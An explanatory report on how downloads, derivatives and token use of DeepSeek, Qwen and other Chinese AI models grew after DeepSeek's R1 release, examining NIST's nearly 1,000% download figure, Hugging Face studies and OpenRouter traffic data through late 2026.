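# The rise in downloads and use of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models after R1

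## The R1 release and NIST's figure of nearly 1,000%

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, builds large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. In January 2025 it released a model named R1 that anyone could download for free. Use of Chinese AI models grew quickly over the next two years, and the technology company Alibaba's Qwen models, rather than DeepSeek's, account for the largest part of that growth. How fast use grew depends on what one counts. In September 2025 the US government reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

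### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek started in 2023 and released several models before R1, but few people outside the field had heard of the company, which ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* calls "hitherto obscure". R1 came out on January 20, 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and this helps most in mathematics and programming. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but kept it closed, so customers could send it questions but could not download the model.

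DeepSeek released R1 for free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model, alter it and build it into a paid product, so long as they keep the copyright notice. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, or parameters, the 671 billion numbers that training adjusts and which determine how the model responds. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Journalists often write "open-source" instead, as Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Is Overhyped but Reminds US to Prioritize AI Investment* (2025) did that month, but DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild R1 exactly.

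Open weights also let people make derivatives, which are models adapted from another model (the base model), for instance by compressing it or by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). DeepSeek released six derivatives itself on the same day as R1. It made them by training smaller models from the Qwen family and from the American company Meta's Llama family on text that R1 had produced. Four of the six carry DeepSeek's name but are built on Qwen models, so anyone trying to separate DeepSeek's growth from Qwen's has to decide which family to count them in.

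R1 caused a stir largely because DeepSeek claimed to have spent a fraction of what American companies were spending. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that R1 showed China had nearly closed the gap with US developers. It linked the stock market's alarm to DeepSeek's claims that it had done this cheaply and without high-end chips. If the claims were true, the American companies' billions had bought less of a lead than investors supposed. Within days of R1's release, DeepSeek's chat app topped Apple's store. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, R1 was the first open model from China to enter the mainstream global rankings, and it soon became the most liked model ever on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing model files. A like takes only one click, so it is evidence of interest more than of use.

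### Three ways to use the model

A person or company can use R1 by downloading the weights, calling the model through an API, or opening DeepSeek's app or website, and each of these is recorded in a different place.

People who download a model's weights run it on their own or rented computers. Download statistics count requests to the website that hosts the model's files, and don't track how the files are used afterward. One copy may serve a bank's entire staff or never be opened, and an automated system may request the same files hundreds of times.

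An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send text to a model running on someone else's machines and get a reply. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that models read and write, which is often a word or part of a word. API traffic for a closed model goes through the company that made it and its chosen partners, but any firm with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model. Many did so with DeepSeek's models. PYMNTS's *Remember DeepSeek?* reports that the three large American cloud companies, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all added R1 to their marketplaces, and that the data company Snowflake began offering DeepSeek after many customers inquired about it. DeepSeek does not see that traffic. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes token counts, but only for the requests it handles.

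The app gives the general public access to R1. App stores publish its rankings, and market-research firms estimate how many people use it. Neither measure counts people who use R1 through another company's product.

So no single source covers all three, and some use is missing from every source. PYMNTS, citing the Chinese government newspaper People's Daily, names telecom operators, brokerages and carmakers in China among the most eager adopters. A brokerage that runs R1 on its own servers may add one recorded download, or none if it got the files from a Chinese site, and the questions its employees then ask the model are not counted.

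### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

The figure of nearly 1,000% comes from an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as CAISI, the name on the evaluation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name, adopted in 2026. The new name follows the federal government's replacement of "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

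CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study the leading Chinese models and publish the results. Its duties also include assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results on September 30, 2025, and lists three DeepSeek models: R1, the updated R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, with three closed American models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4) and one open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

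Most of the evaluation covers performance, price, security and censorship, and CAISI found DeepSeek worse on all four. NIST devotes two sentences of its announcement to adoption. It credits R1's release with driving the adoption of Chinese models generally, and says downloads of DeepSeek models "on model-sharing platforms" had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The announcement does not name the platforms, give a starting number, or specify whether the figure is based on total downloads to date or monthly downloads.

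In a press account of the full evaluation, *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*, Muchai names Hugging Face as the platform. This is plausible because most published download counts come from there, but Muchai wrote for a cryptocurrency news site and is a weaker source than NIST, which refers to "platforms" in the plural. Muchai doesn't give a starting number either. In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) slightly misstates the widely repeated figure of "nearly 1,000%" as "more than 1,000%".

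### What a rise of nearly 1,000% amounts to

A rise of 1,000% adds ten times the starting amount, which makes the total eleven times as large. A rise of "nearly 1,000%" therefore brings the total to a little under eleven times the starting amount.

Whether the count is cumulative matters more than the rounding. If DeepSeek's models had 10 million total downloads by January and 110 million by September, the rise would be 1,000% even if 80 million of the new downloads came in the weeks after R1's release and hardly any came after summer began, because a cumulative total cannot fall. If CAISI instead compared one month with another, developers were still downloading DeepSeek's models at eleven times the January rate some eight months later, which would be good evidence of lasting demand. Muchai mentions a ranking of the most popular models "of all time", which suggests that CAISI used cumulative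 totals for at least part of its analysis, but this is weak evidence that the download figure is also cumulative.

The starting date also matters. A total taken on January 1 predates R1, while a total for all of January includes R1's first twelve days, when curiosity was highest. The same percentage rise would be more impressive if measured from the full-month total.

Then there is the size of the base. CAISI also found, in Muchai's account, that downloads of Qwen models rose 135% over the same period. Next to 1,000% this looks like a poor showing, but percentages favour whoever starts small. The starting numbers in this table are invented, to show the effect:

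| | Downloads at start | Rise | Downloads at end | Downloads added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 million | 1,000% | 110 million | 100 million |
| Qwen | 100 million | 135% | 235 million | 135 million |

In this example, Qwen grows at less than a seventh of DeepSeek's rate and still gains more downloads. DeepSeek adds 10 times its base and Qwen adds 1.35 times its own, so whatever the starting numbers, Qwen gains more if its base was over 7.4 times DeepSeek's (10 divided by 1.35). Qwen finishes with more total downloads if its base was over about 4.7 times DeepSeek's (11 divided by 2.35). Qwen's base appears to have been large, since Muchai also describes Alibaba as closing in on Meta for second place in all-time downloads.

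CAISI also found that developers had shared more modified models built on Alibaba's Qwen than on the models of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined, according to Muchai. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports a similar finding but attributes it to Chinese models as a group, "by some measures". If Muchai's version is right, Qwen's lead over the four American firms doesn't depend on DeepSeek. The evidence on modified models is therefore mostly about Alibaba, whereas the nearly 1,000% figure is about DeepSeek.

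### Growing fast and still behind

The announcement that reported this growth also listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags behind US models, and it quoted Lutnick as saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The two findings are compatible because a company can multiply its downloads by eleven and remain smaller than its rivals. Muchai reports that US firms still had the most downloads on Hugging Face across all models, with OpenAI first. However, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which counts a narrower set of about 1,500 leading open language models, finds that Chinese models overtook American ones that summer.

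Download counts also leave out most of the American side of the comparison, because GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 have no public weights and are used only through APIs and apps. A fair comparison of adoption would need traffic figures from each company, which NIST's announcement doesn't include. The announcement gives figures comparing DeepSeek with US models on performance, cost and security, but its only figure for adoption is the rise in DeepSeek downloads.

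NIST describes CAISI as a key element in its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and both adoption findings suit that purpose. The lag in adoption of Chinese models supports the claim of American dominance, and the growth supports the warning about those models. This is a reason to look closely at which figures the announcement features, but a much weaker reason to doubt the counts themselves.

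Another figure in the evaluation is evidence against a general lag. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter within four weeks of its release, about 25% more than the US open-weight comparison model received in its first month. That model must be gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the evaluation, and the percentage implies that it received about 78 million queries. The comparison is useful because it covers both models at about the same age and on the same service. However, it includes only API use through OpenRouter, whose customers are developers who like to switch between models. Queries also vary in length, from a ten-word question to an entire program, so the total cannot be converted into a number of tokens or users.

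### The comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI reported download counts again in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on November 6, 2025. CAISI evaluated the model that month and published the results on December 12. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. A month after release, however, its downloads from Hugging Face were 10% of R1's at the same age and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. This measurement is better specified than the one in September because it names the platform and covers a fixed period after release, so older models get no credit for having been available longer. It also shows that R1's reception was unusual, since a more capable Chinese model released ten months later drew far fewer downloads.

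The same two percentages imply that OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own, a comparison NIST does not make. Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads were 10% of R1's but less than 5% of gpt-oss's. If the 10% is a rounded 9.5%, gpt-oss still had at least 1.9 times as many downloads as R1. By this measure, the release that made Chinese open models famous was considerably less popular than an American release some six months later.

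DeepSeek V3.1 had beaten gpt-oss on OpenRouter. The two results do not contradict each other, since V3.1 and R1 are different models, but model size probably explains part of the contrast. R1 and V3.1 each have 671 billion parameters and need a server with several expensive processors. Kimi K2 Thinking is larger still, at about a trillion parameters. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, and the smaller, with about 20 billion parameters, runs on a good laptop. Hobbyists and students can download a model of that size and run it themselves, whereas most people who want a full-size DeepSeek model have to rent it through an API or use the app. How much size matters to the comparison depends on what CAISI counted as R1, and NIST's page does not specify whether the total includes the six small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

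## Downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face

Two studies have counted downloads on Hugging Face, and both explain their methods far more fully than CAISI explained its figure of nearly 1,000%. Both found more downloads of Chinese models than American ones, but China's share was 17% in one and 56% in the other. Hugging Face has published a figure of 41%. The three counts differ mainly in which models they include and how they treat repeated downloads, and these choices also determine whether DeepSeek or Qwen ranks higher.

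### How the two studies count

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare passages. They count every request for a model's files as a download, including repeated automated requests. Hugging Face supplied the older figures for six leading developers, and since July 2025 they have recorded every model's total downloads daily. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

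The researchers removed abnormal spikes from the download figures only up to July 10, 2025, so growth after that date may look steeper than it was. That later period includes late July, when Chinese models overtook American ones. The missing correction affects every country's models, though, and Chinese models also gained among new derivatives, which the researchers count separately.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models of all types, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For recent trends, it counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Without this rule, automatic downloads of old models would swamp downloads of new ones. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models,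 loads a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests, though few people use that model for anything else. But the rule also excludes real use, such as by a company still running a model from 2023.

### Why 17%, 41% and 56% can all be right

Longpre and colleagues report that Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads from August 2024 to August 2025 and American models 15.8%, the first time China led. Both shares are small because 57.6% of downloads went to models not attributed to any country: 33.8% to models from unaffiliated individuals and 23.8% to models from international or online groups. Excluding these models, China's share was about 40% and the US share about 37%.

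Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to the company's spring report (Hugging Face, 2026). daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. These figures leave 22.5% for all other developers, but Hugging Face also attributes about half of all-time downloads to developers without a clear home country. The 41% figure therefore probably excludes most of those developers' models or counts them under the country of the base model.

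Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, or 56% of the 2.04 billion total. American models had 723 million.

| Source | Period | China | US | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, all downloads | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| Longpre and colleagues, without models of no country | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | 40% | 37% | 22% |
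| Hugging Face | Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 22.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 | 56% | 35% | 8% |

The last figure is so high because Lambert and Brand leave out the older embedding and image-recognition models that still draw heavy traffic, many of which American developers made. The later end date does not explain it. Their total goes back to November 2023, and the early months lower China's share. In the twelve months to the end of February 2026, Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion of 1.70 billion new downloads in their count, or 62%, while Hugging Face's 41% covers nearly the same months. Lambert and Brand's share is the most useful of the three for judging whose language models developers download, but it includes many repeat downloads of the same files by machines.

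### Why DeepSeek leads in one study and Qwen in the other

Qwen accounts for 942 million, or 82%, of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's count. The other Chinese models have about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. DeepSeek had 128 million in January 2026, when it passed the French company Mistral. Longpre and colleagues instead place DeepSeek ahead of Qwen, with 9.6% of downloads to Qwen's 4.6%.

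Timing explains part of this. Longpre and colleagues cover a year that includes all of R1's launch but ends in August 2025. By then, Qwen had only about 325 million downloads in the other study, roughly a third of its total.

Counting one download per user per day also lowers Qwen's count more than DeepSeek's. Automated tests tend to load small models because these are cheap to run, and Qwen is strongest among small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, as many as OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. DeepSeek leads among the largest models, with 47% of downloads in the class above 250 billion parameters.

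Longpre and colleagues' ranking also credits downloads to whoever uploaded the files. The community account of LM Studio, an app for running models on one's own computer, ranks first with 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models in more convenient formats. One of the ten most downloaded models of that year is a converted copy of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and downloads of such copies don't count toward Qwen's 4.6%. Some downloads of DeepSeek's models are also credited to other accounts, but R1 itself is far too large for most home computers.

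People kept downloading DeepSeek's models after the excitement over R1 passed. Lambert and Brand count 118 million downloads of its models since July 2025, compared with 79 million for OpenAI's. Hugging Face says that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that DeepSeek has stayed competitive by steadily releasing new models.

### How base-model tags produce the derivative counts

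Anyone who publishes a derivative on Hugging Face can name its base model in a tag. Lambert and Brand count these tags if the base model is on their list and the derivative has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that only convert a model for use on personal computers. By this count, the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen had 69% that month, and all other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had about one percentage point combined. The month may have been unusually good for Qwen, since Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand say Qwen's share has usually been 40% or more since May 2025.

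Hugging Face's counts of derivatives are cumulative. In March 2026 it counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives by August, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The Qwen figure was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models, and developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report, puts the Qwen total above 170,000.

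These totals appear to include format conversions. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the summer report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Alibaba made only 54 of them. If the total of 151,448 includes all these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

Counts based on these tags leave out derivatives whose makers did not fill in the tags, which happens often enough that Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to trace the ancestry of the most downloaded models by hand. The counts also leave out models that companies adapt and keep private, and they weight every derivative equally, regardless of downloads. Since 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, most Qwen derivatives are probably little used.

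DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shows how much download totals depend on which company gets the credit. DeepSeek released it with R1 as one of six small models, and built it on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. By late May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads, almost the same as R1's 24.8 million. Lambert and Brand credit these to DeepSeek, which uploaded the model. Longpre and colleagues, in some of their analyses, credit such downloads to the maker of the base model, here Alibaba. The model is itself a Qwen derivative, but a fine-tune that names it as the base counts as a DeepSeek derivative unless its lineage is traced back to Qwen. Moving the model's downloads to Qwen would barely change Qwen's total but would remove a large part of DeepSeek's. Whether they are included could also double a total for "R1", such as the one CAISI compared with Kimi K2 Thinking's.

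National totals have the same problem. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

### Small models and automated downloads

Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and models above 100 billion account for 1%, according to the company's report *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*. These percentages cover only models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻. Most of the downloads are unrelated to chatbots. The AI Wire reports that one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is more than all the Chinese language models in Lambert and Brand's study gained in over two years. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none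 from 2026.

Automated downloads inflate the figures for small models most. Private copies cause undercounting, since a company or cloud provider that runs its own copy adds hardly anything to the count. Both errors probably favour Qwen over DeepSeek, whose models are too large for routine testing and better suited to big shared installations. The figures also omit downloads from Chinese sites such as ModelScope, which lowers the Chinese total. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends hold despite these errors, because the other usage data they examined moves with the download counts. Their argument is stronger for countries than for companies, since DeepSeek is ahead of Qwen on OpenRouter.

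### Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its open-weight models had gained more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Fortune (2026) reported this alongside Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

Three billion downloads in six months is an average of 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, less than a third of that. Their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of May 23, include 27 Qwen models with about 1.3 billion all-time downloads in total. So either Qwen's downloads multiplied over the summer, or Alibaba counts more than these studies do. Alibaba may include downloads from other sites, especially ModelScope, which it runs, or downloads of other kinds of model. It certainly counts derivatives more broadly. CCPIT,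 China's trade promotion council, reports Alibaba's total of more than 300,000 alongside a count of 151,448 on Hugging Face alone.

The 3 billion figure is therefore not closely comparable to the Google and Meta figures. But Qwen's lead does not depend on it. Qwen's 153.6 million downloads in February were more than double those of eight other leading developers combined.

### Comparing models of similar size

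A small model will nearly always have more downloads than a large one, so Lambert and Brand devised a score that compares each model only with others of its size and age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

RAM stands for Relative Adoption Metric. D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among leading models in the same size class, b, at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at that age.

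OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.4 after a week and 0.6 after 90 days. Lambert and Brand see results like these as a sign that American models remain relatively popular, but the gap is partly due to the models' different size classes. At 90 days, a model in gpt-oss-120b's class needed about 475,000 downloads to score 1, while a model in V3.2's class, which includes R1 and other famous releases, needed about 1.1 million. As a result, gpt-oss-120b had 16 times as many downloads as V3.2 (10.3 million against 648,000) but 37 times the score.

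V3.2's score also excludes its later growth, from 648,000 downloads to 16 million within three months. By May 23, before it was 180 days old, the model had the fourth most downloads in its class. The increase may reflect a late success or repeated downloads by a few automated systems, and the counts do not show which. Chinese models as a group do not score badly. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 20 after a month, and a small DeepSeek model for reading text in images scored 15 after two weeks.

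The same data helps explain CAISI's comparison of first-month downloads. Kimi K2 Thinking had 385,000 downloads in its first 30 days. If CAISI counted in the same way, its finding that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss means that gpt-oss had over 7.7 million. The 120-billion-parameter version had only 2.7 million of these, so the version that runs on a laptop would account for about two thirds.

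American companies released more popular open models in autumn 2026. 凤凰网 reports 2.44 million downloads for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. Chinese models still made up most of the most popular open models on Hugging Face.

### Did R1 cause the rise?

The best evidence that R1 encouraged other Chinese companies to release models openly is their behavior afterwards. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other items in 2025, according to Hugging Face, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as much as the year before. Baidu and MiniMax had previously preferred to keep their models closed. Companies rarely reverse such a policy together without a common cause, and R1's success had just shown how much attention an open release could bring.

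But these companies accounted for few of the downloads. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, and at most 80 million of them, or 7%, were of models other than Qwen and DeepSeek.

Qwen, which makes up most of the total, was gaining before R1's release. Lambert and Brand date its rise among derivatives to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1. Their data also shows Qwen in first place in June 2024, but they attribute that month's figure mostly to spam. Chinese open models had also caught up with American ones in quality before R1. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, thanks to DeepSeek V3.

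Meta's troubles are another possible explanation for Qwen's growth. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and Meta's downloads levelled off while Qwen's accelerated. Developers looking for a new default model would have had good reason to choose Qwen even without R1.

R1 may still have helped Qwen, by making foreign developers more willing to try a Chinese model or by pushing Alibaba to release more, but download counts cannot isolate either effect. R1 is a good explanation for DeepSeek's growth and for much of other Chinese companies' rush into open releases, but together these make up less than a fifth of Chinese downloads. For the rest, R1 more likely sped up a rise that had already begun.

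## Tokens served and models used in research

A download shows only that someone fetched a model's files. Token counts measure how much a model is run, and research papers show which models scientists chose to use. Chinese models have gained a lot of ground by both measures since R1. DeepSeek is far ahead of Qwen in tokens served, but Qwen is used in far more papers.

### What OpenRouter records

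OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account and one API. For each request, it logs the model and the number of input and output tokens. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion of these tokens. They report that the service has millions of users and that more than half of its use is outside the United States. About 83% of tokens were in English and 5% in simplified Chinese, so customers in China were probably a small minority. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, also pointed to customers outside China in 2026, when he said, as quoted by Dataconomy, that Chinese open models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Agentic flows are automated jobs in which a model works through many steps by itself.

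OpenRouter's data excludes traffic sent directly to a model developer's own API, a cloud company, a private server or a consumer app, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out. This leaves out usage in both countries, since large American companies often buy Claude or GPT directly or through their cloud provider, and Chinese companies run DeepSeek on their own machines. Firms that have settled on one model also have little reason to pay an intermediary.

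Token counts also consist mostly of input. By late 2025 the average request had over 6,000 tokens of prompt and about 400 of reply. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 tokens of input, so one can add as much to the total as 200 questions of 100 tokens each.

### From 3% to 73% of open-model tokens

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly token figures for the ten most-used open models. The Chinese share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten.

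DeepSeek accounted for most of the early rise. Its V3 and R1 models had 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025, but DeepSeek's share fell to 31.1% by January 2026 because developers had moved to other Chinese models. The phone maker Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2% within about a month of releasing its MiMo-V2-Flash model.

These are shares of open models only, and closed models still handled most of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues put Chinese open models' weekly share of all traffic at as little as 1.2% in late 2024 and nearly 30% in the highest weeks of 2025. It averaged 13.0% over the year to November 2025, compared with 13.7% for open models from elsewhere and about 70% for closed models from outside China.

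Over that year DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, Qwen's 5.6 trillion and Meta's 4.0 trillion. Role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's. Among people who started with R1 in April 2025, the proportion still active rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to users returning after trying the alternatives and preferring DeepSeek.

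### The week of November 16 to 22, 2026

OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026. Chinese models processed 111.16 trillion of those tokens and American models 19.21 trillion, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Chinese models had now led for 30 consecutive weeks.

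Both sums cover only the nine most-used models, six Chinese and three American, which together processed 130.37 trillion tokens. Lower-ranked models processed the other 79.63 trillion, or 38% of the total, and the report does not assign those tokens to either country.

The missing tokens cannot reverse the result for this week. Even if all of them had gone to American models, the American total would be 98.84 trillion, still below 111.16 trillion. But the size of the lead is very uncertain. It is almost six to one in the published sums and would shrink to about 12% in that extreme case.

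The evidence for a Chinese lead is weaker in the earlier weeks of the streak. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese models 61.2 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens for the week of September 7 to 13. That is less than half, so the sums alone don't prove a Chinese lead that week. But to overtake Chinese models, American models would have needed about 90% of the unassigned tokens, even if Chinese models got none of the rest. This is implausible because Chinese companies have so many moderately popular models. The 30-week lead is very likely real, at least for the later weeks, but comparing top-nine sums is a poor way to measure it.

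The weakness of this measure became clear the following week, when two Chinese news outlets published different ratios from the same data. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍；DeepSeek连续六周位居第一，腾讯混元冲进前二*, counted the top nine models and found that Chinese models had processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, counted the top ten and got about 9 times. The additional model, an American one with 4.3 trillion tokens, accounted for the entire difference. Such lists can also leave out Chinese use. No Chinese model was in the top nine in the week of December 1, 2025, although Chinese open models had accounted for nearly 30% of all tokens in some weeks that year.

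In the newest figures, for November 30 to December 6, Chinese models led in call volume for the 32nd week in a row, though by less than the week before (央广网, *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*, 2026).

| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Top Chinese models | Top American models | Assigned to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) | 35% |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 (53%) | 19.2 (9%) | 38% |
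| November 23–29 | 252 | 165.9 (66%) | 18.3 (7%) | 27% |
| November 30–December 6 | 235 | 135.4 (58%) | 21.3 (9%) | 33% |

DeepSeek accounts for most of the Chinese total. In the last of these weeks, two of its models, V4.1 Flash and an October update to it, processed about 42% of all tokens on OpenRouter and nearly three quarters of the Chinese total. The update alone processed 85.9 trillion tokens, down from a record 100 trillion. None of Alibaba's Qwen models were among the ten most used in the thirty days to December 7, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

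### Counting requests instead

OpenRouter also publishes the number of text requests, and Chinese companies no longer lead by that measure. 央广网 reports that four American companies received 46.9% of requests in the latest week and four Chinese companies received 43.9%. These eight companies account for over 90% of requests, so the share left unassigned is much smaller than in the token totals. DeepSeek was still the largest developer, with 30.6%, followed by OpenAI with 21.4% and Google with 17.6%.

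Requests to DeepSeek's models had a calculated average length of about 40,000 tokens, compared with about 29,000 across OpenRouter. Agents probably explain much of this, since an agent fixing a program may resend the same files to the model at every step.

Longer requests also inflate OpenRouter's overall growth in tokens. Tokens rose about 38-fold between the first week of December 2025 and the same week of 2026, while requests rose from about 1.1 billion to 8.16 billion, a little over sevenfold. The rest of the growth came from requests becoming about five times as long.

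### Tokens and spending

Chinese models do less well by spending than by tokens. OpenRouter publishes spending by task, and 刘's report on November 16 to 22 gives the shares for writing code to a specification, which made up 16.2% of all spending on the service. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of that spending, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash was sixth with 5.2%, although it processed 31% of all tokens that week.

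DeepSeek's relative price can't be calculated from the last two percentages, because one covers all traffic and the other a single kind of work. Vercel, an American company that runs a similar service for business applications, publishes shares of tokens and spending for all its traffic. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending in July 2026, and its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as those of all other developers. DeepSeek was also heavily used on Vercel's service, ranking second in tokens with more than twice Google's volume, but it and all the other developers together received only the remaining 35% of spending.

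Spending is also a biased measure, because a high price raises a model's share even if few people use it. It is still good evidence of what customers will pay for when they could switch to something cheaper by changing one line of code. Kimi's second place in spending shows that they will sometimes choose a more expensive Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro processed only about a sixteenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's leading model in the week to December 7.

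### Low prices and free access

Tencent charges half a yuan, roughly seven US cents, for a million tokens of input to its Hy4 flash model, according to 宋. Input that the model has recently processed costs a twenty-fifth of that. At these prices, a developer can resend a whole codebase with each request, or run a task five times and keep the best answer, for little money.

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell 83%. In the latest four-week period, tokens rose 39% over the previous period and spending stayed about the same. Part of the fall in the average price must come from customers moving to cheaper models, which is also a reason Chinese models gained. The data does not separate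 this shift from price cuts.

A low price alone does not make a model widely used. When Aubakirova and colleagues compared models in 2025, they found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Some models that cost a few cents per million tokens, including an old, small Qwen model, had almost no users. A low price seems to increase the use of models that are already good enough for the job.

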